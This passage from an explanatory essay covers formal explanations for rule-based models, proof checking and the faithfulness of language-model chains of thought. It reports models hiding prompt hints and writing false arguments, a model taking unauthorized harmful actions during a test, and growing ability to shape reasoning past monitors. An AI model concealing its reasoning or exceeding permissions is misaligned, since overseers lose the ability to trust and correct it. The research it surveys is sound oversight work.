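A robot with a full battery waits during a storm. Its path through the decision tree is "the battery was not low, and there was a storm". The robot checked the battery, but it would also have waited with a low one, so the abductive explanation is just "there was a storm".

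The tree can be extended with more questions that can each make the robot wait, such as whether it has a flat tire. If there are m questions and only the last one gives a reason to wait, the path lists m features but the abductive explanation contains one. Reordering the questions only changes which reason comes at the end of the long path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large, even in a tree of the smallest possible size. They also found it in textbook examples and in trees produced by algorithms that search for an optimal tree.

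Unnecessary tests are harder to spot when a decision tree has more branches. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) examines a tree for tic-tac-toe data with five yes-or-no features. One path tests all five, but the values of features 3 and 5 alone guarantee the output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show this by listing all eight combinations of the other three features, and they doubt that most people would notice it from the tree. Six of the tree's eight paths include at least one unnecessary feature. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, the longest paths have 19 tests, and they found that at least 10 of the tests on one of these paths were unnecessary. Izza and colleagues worry that such extra conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

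One could object that a few extra conditions do no harm in a small tree. Marques-Silva accepts that they don't make an explanation incorrect, but replies that if redundancy were acceptable, an explanation that listed every feature would be too. This goes too far, since a path with 5 features out of 50 still shows that the other 45 weren't needed. An engineer may also want the full path as a record of what the tree tested. The extra conditions matter more to somebody trying to change the outcome. A customer told that the robot waited because "the battery was not low, and there was a storm" might think that it would have left with a low battery.

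### When the rule that applied isn't enough

A decision list can have the opposite problem as well, because the rule that produced the output may leave out something essential. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example equivalent to this list, where A to F are yes-or-no features and E plays no part:

1. If A and C, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, output 0.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, output 1.
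4. Otherwise, if D and F, output 0.
5. Otherwise, if neither A nor C, output 1.
6. Otherwise, if F, output 0.
7. Otherwise, output 1.

If only B, D and F are true, rule 2 applies and the output is 0. The obvious explanation is "B, D and F", but these features don't guarantee the output, because rule 1 would have applied first if A and C had also been true. An abductive explanation is "D and F, but not C". It includes C, which isn't in rule 2, and omits rule 2's condition B, because rule 4 would have given the same output without it.

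An abductive explanation can also name a feature the program never checked. Suppose all the features are false, so rule 5 applies and the output is 1. "F is false" is an abductive explanation, since every rule that outputs 0 requires F. But a program that checks each rule's conditions from left to right and stops at the first that fails rejects rule 2 at B and rule 4 at D, so it reaches rule 5 without checking F. The explanation is sufficient but not faithful, like the late hour in the delivery robot's case.

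The same case has a second abductive explanation, "A and D are false". To change the output to 0, someone would have to make F true and make either A or D true. In general, a counterfactual change alters the output only if it breaks every sufficient reason for that output.

### Why these explanations are hard to find

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proved that finding even one abductive explanation for a decision list is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every list would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

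Their proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a set of constraints. For example, a depot manager may need a Saturday roster on which Ann or Bob works, but Bob and Carol don't both work. Each constraint becomes a rule that rejects the rosters that break it:

1. If neither Ann nor Bob works, reject.
2. Otherwise, if Bob and Carol both work, reject.
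3. Otherwise, accept.

A real depot might have hundreds of such rules, each as easy to read as these. If no roster can meet all the constraints, the list rejects every roster whatever its details, so the abductive explanation for any rejection is empty. If some roster can meet them, the explanation for any roster the list rejects has to name at least one person. So a fast way to find abductive explanations would also be a fast way to find out whether an acceptable roster exists.

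Decision trees are easier because each input follows exactly one path. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a program can visit every endpoint with a different output and check whether the fixed values block the path to it. In a list, an input reaches a rule only by failing all the earlier ones, and there may be several ways to fail each. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev showed that even deciding whether a list's output can change at all is NP-complete (also hard, in the same sense).

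These results concern the worst case. On the lists and trees in Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's experiments, a solver removed the unnecessary features in a small fraction of a second per case. The hardness matters more for a person working from a printed list. The researchers tested a method simple enough to do by hand. It takes the conditions of the rule that applied and adds one failed condition from each earlier rule. On some data sets, about half the conditions in the resulting explanations were unnecessary on average.

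### Rules that contradict each other

The rules in a decision set have no order, so two that predict different classes can apply to the same case. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, illustrate this with four artificial rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Salary above 0, size not 140, age above 10, color blue, weight above 80 | 1 |
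| R2 | Salary above 0, size 140 | 1 |
| R3 | Salary above 0, weight above 90 | 1 |
| R4 | Size above 120, weight below 85 | 0 |

A blue item with a salary above 0, an age of 30, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 satisfies both R1, which predicts class 1, and R4, which predicts class 0. The program needs some way to break the tie. If it outputs 1, the explanation has to include the tie-breaking method as well as R1, because R4 also applied.

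R1 has two unnecessary conditions as well. The example comes with background knowledge that a salary above 0 implies an age of at least 18, so the age condition adds nothing. Siala and colleagues call this *local* redundancy. The size condition is *globally* redundant, which means a reader has to check other rules to see that it is unnecessary. If the size were 140, R2 would predict class 1 anyway.

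Even four rules are easy to misread. The paper describes R3 as redundant too, but a red item with a salary above 0, a size of 130 and a weight of 95 satisfies only R3, so deleting R3 would change the result for that item. The rules may contain a misprint.

Siala and colleagues then looked for these problems in models that widely used tools had learned from public data sets. They tested 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a machine learning toolkit. The analysis of 21 trees ran past the one-hour limit. The other 175 all had globally redundant conditions, like the battery check in the depot tree, and these made up 33% of conditions on average. The redundant conditions can't always be removed together, because removing one can make another necessary.

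Decision sets can contain conflicting rules, but trees can't, because each case follows only one path through a tree. The researchers counted the pairs of rules that predicted different outcomes and checked whether any possible case satisfied both. On average, about 50% of these pairs overlapped in decision sets from a tool called Orange, and 99% overlapped in sets from another tool, Boomer.

A pair counts if even one possible case produces a conflict, so these figures don't mean that half of Orange's real cases do. The check excluded only simple contradictions, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, so some overlaps may involve cases that never occur. Boomer's overlaps are deliberate, because it combines many rules to make more accurate predictions than any one of them could. But its sets had 97 rules on average, and a person learns little about the output from reading one of them.

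### Cleaning up the rules

Better learning methods reduce the problem. Siala and colleagues also tested 177 classification trees from Interpretable AI, a tool that searches for optimal trees. Only 135 had globally redundant conditions, which made up an average of 10% of conditions in those trees.

A program can also delete redundant rules and conditions one at a time, though the final set depends on the order of deletion. Siala and colleagues proved that cleaning a set can let a person read explanations directly from its rules. If no rules conflict, no condition is redundant, and every condition gives a feature's exact value, then the features in whichever rule applies are an abductive explanation.

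But deleting redundant conditions doesn't resolve conflicts. Resolving them may require learning different rules, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method that guaranteed a rule set with no conflicts and a prediction for every case. Deleting conditions from a tree can also leave rules that no longer form a tree. If we drop the battery condition from the depot tree's second path, the rules become "if the battery is low, wait" and "if there is a storm, wait". Both now apply to a robot with a low battery in a storm, which is harmless because both tell it to wait.

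Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see good reasons to use trees and lists, partly because programs can compute exact explanations for them efficiently. Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that model size was still an obstacle to doing this for neural networks. Rudin's recommendation to use readable models instead of black boxes therefore holds up fairly well, but people will often need a program to explain even a readable model. A short explanation may still omit the reason for the rule itself, as MYCIN's did for tetracycline. The formal work also uses shortness as a proxy for understanding, but only tests on people can confirm that they understand an explanation.

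### A proof of 200 terabytes

Removing unnecessary steps helps only if what remains is short. Sometimes the shortest argument anyone has is far too long to read.

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether every whole number can be colored red or blue without any triple being all one color. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored this way, but no such coloring exists once 7,825 is included.

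A computer can check a coloring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that no valid coloring exists for the first 7,825 is much harder, because the number of possible colorings has more than 2,300 digits. The researchers expressed the problem as constraints, two for each triple, one ruling out all red and the other ruling out all blue. They split it into a million parts, split each part again, and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 2,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 190,000 years to finish it.

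A *proof checker* can verify the proof without repeating the search. Most steps add a new constraint, for example that certain numbers can't all be red. The checker assumes that they are all red and follows the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red. If this leads to a triple of one color, the new constraint is safe to add. Other steps don't follow from the earlier constraints, but the checker confirms that they can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For instance, the researchers fixed the color of 2,520, which is safe because swapping red and blue throughout any solution gives another solution. The proof ends when the constraints contradict one another.

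The proof is faithful because the solvers record their steps as they work, and sufficient because those steps establish the result. It is usable for confirming the theorem but not for understanding it. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. A mathematician who wants to know why the limit is 7,824 and not 7,000 or 9,000 won't find an answer simple enough for a person to grasp.

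By 2026, AI systems were solving major problems in many fields of mathematics, and the gap between proof and understanding had become a subject of public dispute. That September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a statement that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas, and mathematicians must be willing to develop those ideas afterward.

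Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that some human proofs already exceed what one person can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen argues that it may take a whole community to interpret an AI system's proof, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw.

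This is a fair reply about length, but people wrote the classification, so someone understood each part when writing it, whereas nobody has to understand any part of the Pythagorean proof. A community also needs time to interpret a proof, and someone supervising a fleet of robots can't wait years for that, as mathematicians may be able to.

### What a proof checker gives an overseer

A proof checker lets people rely on a conclusion without trusting the solver that found it. They have to trust only the checker, which can be a much simpler program. The solver may be enormous, badly written or even designed to deceive, but a correct checker will reject any invalid proof it produces.

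The overseer also has much less to read. In the Pythagorean case, a person can skip the 200-terabyte proof and examine how the researchers turned the question into constraints, which takes a few lines to describe. The formula about landing on an occupied runway is even shorter, but somebody still has to notice that it covers only the agent's beliefs, because the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong property.

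A checked proof also doesn't show the overseer what to do next. Suppose a program proves that no Saturday roster meets all of the depot's constraints. The manager can stop looking for one, but still needs to know which constraint to relax. A small set of constraints that conflict on their own, such as three people's requests for the same day off, would be more useful than the full proof. Solvers can search for such sets, much as they search for abductive explanations.

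The checker also takes the premises as given, so it would have approved the delivery robot's detour on the day the switch was jammed.

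## Can a language model's reasoning be held to the same standard?

MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules it used to reach its conclusions. A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, but its knowledge is spread over billions of weights, so there are no rules to check the explanation against. The same network produces both the answer and the reasons given for it.

There are two ways to hold a language model to the standard of a reasoning system. One is to test whether the text it writes before answering is a faithful explanation of its answer. The other is to have the model translate the problem into logic, so that a solver can draw the conclusion or a verifier can check it.

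### How a chain of thought arises

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far, including its own output, through many layers of arithmetic that produce a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers first got models to write a chain of thought by asking them to reason step by step before answering. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which typically rewards chains that end in correct answers. This encourages reasoning that helps the model answer correctly, whether or not it fully explains how the model reached its answer.

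Writing out the steps often helps a model reach its answer. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model can write "47 × 30 = 1,410" and "47 × 6 = 282", then read both numbers when it adds them to get 1,692. The model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain can change the answer and isn't necessarily a story made up afterward.

It isn't a trace either. MYCIN's engine added to the history tree whenever it tried a rule, but no part of a language model writes down what happens in its layers. The chain is simply more output, and the prompt can affect the answer with or without it:

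- prompt → chain of thought → answer
- prompt → answer

The model can still read the prompt when it writes the answer, so something in the prompt can influence the answer directly without appearing in the chain of thought. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it. They also alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes, to test whether it depends on the chain.

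### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues made the hint test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The models shifted toward the favored answer even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

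Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are out of date. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a user's remark or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint, and they corrected the results for switches that would have happened by chance. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

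In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer.

Inventing an argument is worse than leaving out a hint, and Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava think the hint test confuses the two. In work from a 2026 conference, described by Exame, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For example, a hint toward option C might lead a model to examine C first and find a real argument for it. That argument would have helped produce the answer, even though the chain left out what prompted it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures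 of faithfulness.

This is a fair criticism, since an explanation can be faithful without being complete, like the robot's explanation that "the gate was closed". But for someone overseeing a model, the missing cause may be the one that matters. If a model finds an answer key it shouldn't have and then writes a sound argument for the answer, a reader of the chain of thought will think the model solved the problem unaided.

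A researcher can also change the facts that a model cites as its reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took unauthorized harmful actions during a test. The model's stated reason was that its targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person, but the model took the harmful actions just as often. If the stated reason had driven the behavior, removing it should have made a difference. The delivery robot would pass the equivalent test, because changing the sensor reading to "open" changes its route.

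### Changing the written steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues shortened a model's chains of thought, reworded them or inserted mistakes into them, then had the model answer from the altered text. In the multiplication example, a researcher could change 282 to 292. If the model then answers 1,702, it is using the written numbers. If it still answers 1,692, it has either computed the product without using the written steps or corrected the mistake without writing the correction.

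The effect of writing a chain of thought varied by task. It changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on their chains less than smaller ones did.

If the answer changes in this test, the text influenced it, but a hint in the prompt may have influenced it too. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original chain was useless, because the model may have ignored the inserted mistake because it looked out of place.

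Chains of thought do worse on sufficiency, because a language model has no explicit rules that could guarantee its decision. Its chain might be a valid argument for the answer, as the multiplication steps are, but that only shows that the answer is correct, not that the model will give it. The program may pick different tokens on another run. A chain's premises can also be false, and fluent text makes this harder to notice.

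Chains of thought are still very useful for catching misbehavior. An engineer who reads "the test keeps failing, so I'll delete it" knows what to stop. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring chains for misbehavior as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this "A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" in its subtitle. A chain that shows misbehavior is good reason to investigate, but a chain that shows none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

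### Reasoning that is never written

A chain of thought can't reveal steps that the model carries out only in its layers. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied how capable a model is when it has to answer without written working, and how well it can control what its chain contains. Both bear on how much a monitor can learn from the chain.

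They found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. A base model is the network before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. One likely reason is that accurate prediction sometimes requires calculation. To predict what comes after "47 × 36 =" in a document that shows no working, a model has to do the multiplication in its layers.

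Some changes to the network's architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped transformer", a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. Looping allows more computation between one written token and the next.

Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent. Инк, a Russian business outlet, adds that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at getting past a monitor. A model that can shape its chain isn't necessarily using that ability to deceive.

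Written reasoning also costs money. In earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of reasoning sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power, so a company answering millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the large one.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

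Training may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for chains that are informative about its own output. Their measure is *mutual information*. In simplified form, for a chain C and an output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is how uncertain a reader is about the output before seeing the chain, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If an agent is equally likely to approve or refuse an order, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the chain leaves the reader 90% sure, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain has supplied about 0.53 bits.

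Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed them. The chains became easier to monitor in all three. In models with undamaged chains, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the chain more relevant to the final answer.

But a text can predict an output without having helped to produce it. The invented story that the delivery robot went around "to save time" would let a reader predict the detour. So the training should make chains more useful to a monitor, but finding out whether they were more faithful would require something like the altered-steps test.

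### Agents that consult written rules

Giving a language model explicit rules makes it look more like a reasoning system. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Think Before You Act* with four agents that forecast demand, order goods, deal with suppliers and restock warehouses for supermarkets. Before an agent runs, a program looks up the rules that apply to it and adds them to its prompt. The agent states what it intends to do and reasons about whether the rules allow it. It then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates the decision to a human manager. It also records the rules and its reasoning in a log that can't be overwritten.

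Most of the seven rules include a reason. For instance, orders over $10,000 need human approval "because high-value orders carry significant financial risk". MYCIN's tetracycline rule included no reason. Bandara and colleagues expect reasons to help a model apply a rule in cases its author didn't foresee, as reasons do for employees, but they didn't compare rules with and without reasons.

The researchers ran four scenarios ten times each, with different wording:

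| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submit a $45,000 order | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact an unverified supplier at a user's prompting | Switch to a verified supplier | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

The agent made 38 correct decisions out of 40, or 95%. In both errors, it retrieved the right rules and wrote a record that correctly identified the problem, but still reached the wrong conclusion. The delivery robot's inference engine can't fail like this unless it has a bug, but a language model that has written down "if A then B" and A may still write "not B".

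Bandara and colleagues also report 100% "escalation precision", meaning all 19 escalations were justified. But 20 runs called for escalation, and the one the agent missed was an order for $45,000. An overseer would probably worry more about that order than about a few unnecessary alerts. With only 40 runs, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

All 40 records were complete, including the two for the wrong decisions, so completeness won't help an auditor find the errors. The evaluation also didn't test whether the rules cited in a record had produced the decision. If an engineer deleted the $10,000 rule and ran the $45,000 order again, the agent should still escalate, because a separate rule requires human confirmation for every purchase order. To learn whether the $10,000 rule had any effect, the engineer would have to delete the other rule first.

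Bandara and colleagues argue that building rules into an agent's reasoning works better than enforcing them from outside, because an outside filter can't handle cases that its rules don't cover. Their evidence is the scenario with the unverified supplier, in which a user's misleading request fooled the agent in only one run out of ten. But the rule was to contact only suppliers on a list, so an ordinary program could have looked up the name and blocked the message every time. Bandara and colleagues themselves recommend adding such a layer where decisions have to be consistent.

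### From a policy to a formula

Some policies only require looking up a name on a list, which is easy to program. Others need several steps of inference, and for these a language model can translate the policy into logic and pass the formulas to a solver. The $10,000 rule is short enough to work through in full: "All procurement orders exceeding $10,000 require human approval before execution." Suppose order A is for $12,000.

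1. The model translates the rule. For every order x, total(x) > 10,000 → approval(x).
2. It translates the case as total(A) = 12,000.
3. The solver checks whether approval(A) follows. It assumes the opposite, that order A does not need approval, and looks for a way to make all the statements true together. There is none, because 12,000 is more than 10,000, so approval(A) follows.
4. The program reports that order A needs approval and lists the rule and the fact that the solver used.

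This explanation is faithful to the solver's inference and sufficient for its conclusion. The solver can't retrieve the right rule and then ignore it, as the supermarket agents did twice.

Now suppose order B is for $6,000. The rule requires approval for orders above the limit and leaves smaller orders open, so the solver should be unable to prove either that B needs approval or that it doesn't. But people often say "if" when they mean "if and only if", and a model could easily translate the rule that way:

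total(x) > 10,000 ↔ approval(x)

The solver proves from this formula that order B does not need approval. The inference is valid, and a proof checker would accept it. But the company also requires a manager to review every change of supplier during a disruption, whatever the order's value. If order B goes to a replacement supplier during a disruption, it will be sent without the required review because the solver proved that it did not need approval.

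If the disruption rule were added to the solver, the two formulas would contradict each other for order B, which would expose the mistake as long as the program checks for contradictions. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so a program without this check could prove that B needs approval, that it doesn't, or both, depending on the query.

The model can also mistranslate the case. Suppose an order costs €9,500 and the model records the total as 9,500, without the currency. At $1.10 to the euro, the order is worth $10,450, so it needs approval even under the correct rule. The solver will report an unwarranted fact in the same way as a warranted one.

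A solver usually rejects a formula with a missing bracket or an undefined symbol, but it can't detect when a well-formed formula means the wrong thing. Somebody has to compare the formula with the original policy. This is manageable for the rules, because a company can translate its policy once, have an expert correct the translation, and reuse it for every order. But the facts differ for each order, and nobody will check them all by hand.

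### How often is the translation right?

Published figures often don't measure translation accuracy. In *Logic-LM* (2023), Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 translate puzzles for a solver. On one set of deduction problems, accuracy rose from 68% with an ordinary chain of thought to 80% with the solver. On questions from a law school admission test, which are harder to put into formulas, it rose from 35% to 43%. Models have improved greatly since then. These figures also count correct final answers, and a wrong formula can produce a correct answer by luck. For example, the "if and only if" translation gives the same result on order A as the correct one.

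In the more recent *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services report a much higher figure for a system that checks statements against a company's policies. A model first translates the policy into formal logic, with optional human help. When somebody submits a statement, the system translates it several times and checks whether the translations are logically equivalent. They report more than 99% *soundness*, which means that the system almost never approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy.

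Soundness doesn't measure how many valid statements such a system fails to confirm, and a cautious system may leave many unconfirmed. Repeated translation is best at catching random errors. If a model consistently interprets "if" as "if and only if", its translations will all agree but be wrong. An expert therefore still needs to review the policy itself.

Even if the rules are translated perfectly, a system can't apply a rule when a fact it depends on is missing. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) describes simulated cars that share what they see at junctions. Each car turns a description of its surroundings into logical statements and sends some of them to a roadside computer. The computer applies 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook and sends back conclusions such as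 which car has the right of way. A language model in each car then chooses what to do.

The cars can't send everything, so the researchers compared two ways of choosing what to send. When the cars sent the statements most relevant to the rules, they completed all ten scenarios without a collision. When they chose statements uniformly, every scenario had at least one collision, with 16 in total. The computer may have a rule that a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian in the intersection, but it can't apply the rule if no car has reported the pedestrian.

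The roadside computer can prove that a simulated car has to stop, but the language model receives this as one more input and could still make the car continue. The proof explains why the computer advised stopping, but whether the car stops depends on whether the model follows that advice.

### A verifier between the model and the wheels

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system that closes that gap by checking an action before the car carries it out. A program describes the traffic to a language model in template sentences. The model reasons step by step and returns a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate and stay in the lane". A verifier goes down the list, and the car takes the first action that passes. If none passes, or the model doesn't respond in time, the car follows a separate fail-safe plan.

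The model has to choose from a fixed menu, and each item on the menu already has a formula in temporal logic. This avoids most of the translation problem, since nobody has to trust a model to write a new formula in traffic. The verifier combines the action's formula with formalized traffic rules and uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the car could get into while obeying the combined formula φ and avoiding obstacles. The action passes if there is always at least one such state:

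ℛₖ(φ) ≠ ∅ for every time step k up to the limit h

Here ℛₖ(φ) is the set of reachable states at step k, and ∅ is the empty set. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second in a single lane, and a truck has stopped 40 meters ahead. The model first chooses to keep the same speed. Every way of keeping that speed makes the car hit the truck after 2.7 seconds, so the set is empty and the verifier rejects the action. The model's second choice is to decelerate. Gentle braking would not stop the car in time, but braking at 6 meters per second squared would stop it in about 19 meters. Some safe states remain, so the verifier accepts the action and can give those states to the motion planner as a constraint.

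Model checking covered a symbolic agent's possible decisions before it was deployed. SanDRA instead checks each decision in the current situation, so it doesn't need to predict everything the language model might do. An error in the model's chain of thought can lead to a poor ranking, but the verifier will still reject an action that leaves no safe path.

The guarantee is limited because the reachable states generally can't be calculated exactly. Lin and colleagues instead use a slightly larger set that includes all of them. If this set is empty, there is certainly no safe way to carry out the action. Otherwise, there might still be no safe way, so the motion planner has to find an actual path. The guarantee also depends on predictions of where other road users will go. The researchers tested the system with the most likely movement of each vehicle and with a set of possible movements. The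 second approach is safer but leaves the car less room. In the Tempe crash, the software predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, and a verifier using that prediction would have let the car continue.

SanDRA can explain very well why it rejected an action. "Keeping the same speed would hit the truck within 2.7 seconds" is faithful and sufficient, a passenger could understand it, and it is warranted if the sensor data about the truck is correct. But if slowing down gradually and stopping would both have passed verification, the verifier can't explain why the car slowed down gradually. That choice depends on the language model's ranking, and the only account of the ranking is the chain of thought.

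There may be no reason for the order of the lower-ranked actions. Lin and colleagues adapt a model to driving by training it on recorded trips, with the human driver's action ranked first. When a training example needs more actions, they add other feasible ones below it in random order. If the verifier rejects such a model's first choice and the car takes the second, the model's training gives it no basis for ranking the second above the third, however sensible its written reasons sound.

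## Do explanations help people oversee a machine?

Someone who oversees a machine has to decide when to leave it alone and when to step in. Explanations should make that decision easier, and researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether they do. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

Suppose an operator reads a delivery robot's message, "Gate reads closed, no code, going around." A researcher could ask whether the operator likes the message or trusts the robot more because of it. The researcher could also ask the operator to predict what the robot would do in a new situation, or jam the switch on a gate and see whether the operator notices the robot's mistake.

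Oversight depends directly on how well people can predict the robot's behavior and catch its mistakes, not on how much they like its explanations or trust it. An operator who likes the robot's messages may read more of them but still miss a jammed switch. Greater trust is useful only if the robot is reliable, and is otherwise dangerous.

### The pancake robot and the rescue drone

Winikoff tested the coffee agent's kind of explanation on people recruited online. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations of what the machines did, another saw contrastive explanations, and a control group saw none. The survey drew 161 responses. Winikoff excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

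| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no clear preference in two | Not asked |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not asked |
| Trust in the system | Higher with contrastive for both machines (p = 0.009 and 0.042) | No significant difference for either kind |
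| Self-rated understanding | Higher with contrastive in one scenario (p = 0.041) | Not asked |
| Belief that the system did what it should | Higher with contrastive in two scenarios (p = 0.005 and 0.040) | Lower with full explanations in two scenarios (p = 0.010 and 0.012) |

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither kind increased trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, full explanations made people less confident that the machine had acted correctly. When participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the full explanation in those same two scenarios. A designer who relied on these preferences would have chosen the explanations that lowered people's confidence.

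Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Kaptein and colleagues had also found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, and speculated that people had learned nothing new from them. Trust also depended partly on people's existing attitudes. Those who trusted technology in general tended to trust the pancake robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38).

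None of this shows whether explanations help people catch errors. Winikoff describes the system as trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate, but an explanation that persuaded people whether or not the system was right would have scored just as well. A test of oversight would need some scenarios in which the robot makes a mistake, such as flipping a pancake before the first side is ready.

The survey by Merhout and Inclezan included a flawed explanation, the one about Howard's shifts that relied on an unfinished search. Ten of the 12 people rated their understanding of it at 4 or 5 out of 5. Five wanted more information, compared with three for the sound explanation about Zelda, and one asked to see all the reasons instead of a note about other possible schedules. These results show that people can find a flawed explanation easy to follow, but Merhout and Inclezan didn't ask anyone to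 look for errors, so we can't tell how many people would have found this one.

### Learning the machine's rules

Donald Michie proposed a more demanding test in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it well enough that people measurably improve at the task. We can confirm that a program is a strong learner by looking at its output, but we need an experiment on people to confirm that it is ultra-strong.

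Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the first successful one in 2018. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply a program's definition of it to new cases. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then investigated whether such help could backfire. They measured an explanation's effect as

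effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after learning without it

and called the explanation harmful if the result was negative.

They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. For example, to win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other.

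Participants answered 15 questions, practiced on nine positions, and answered 15 more. Everyone saw the correct moves during practice, but only one group saw explanations generated from the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group:

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no significant difference.
- For wins in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better (p = 0.028).
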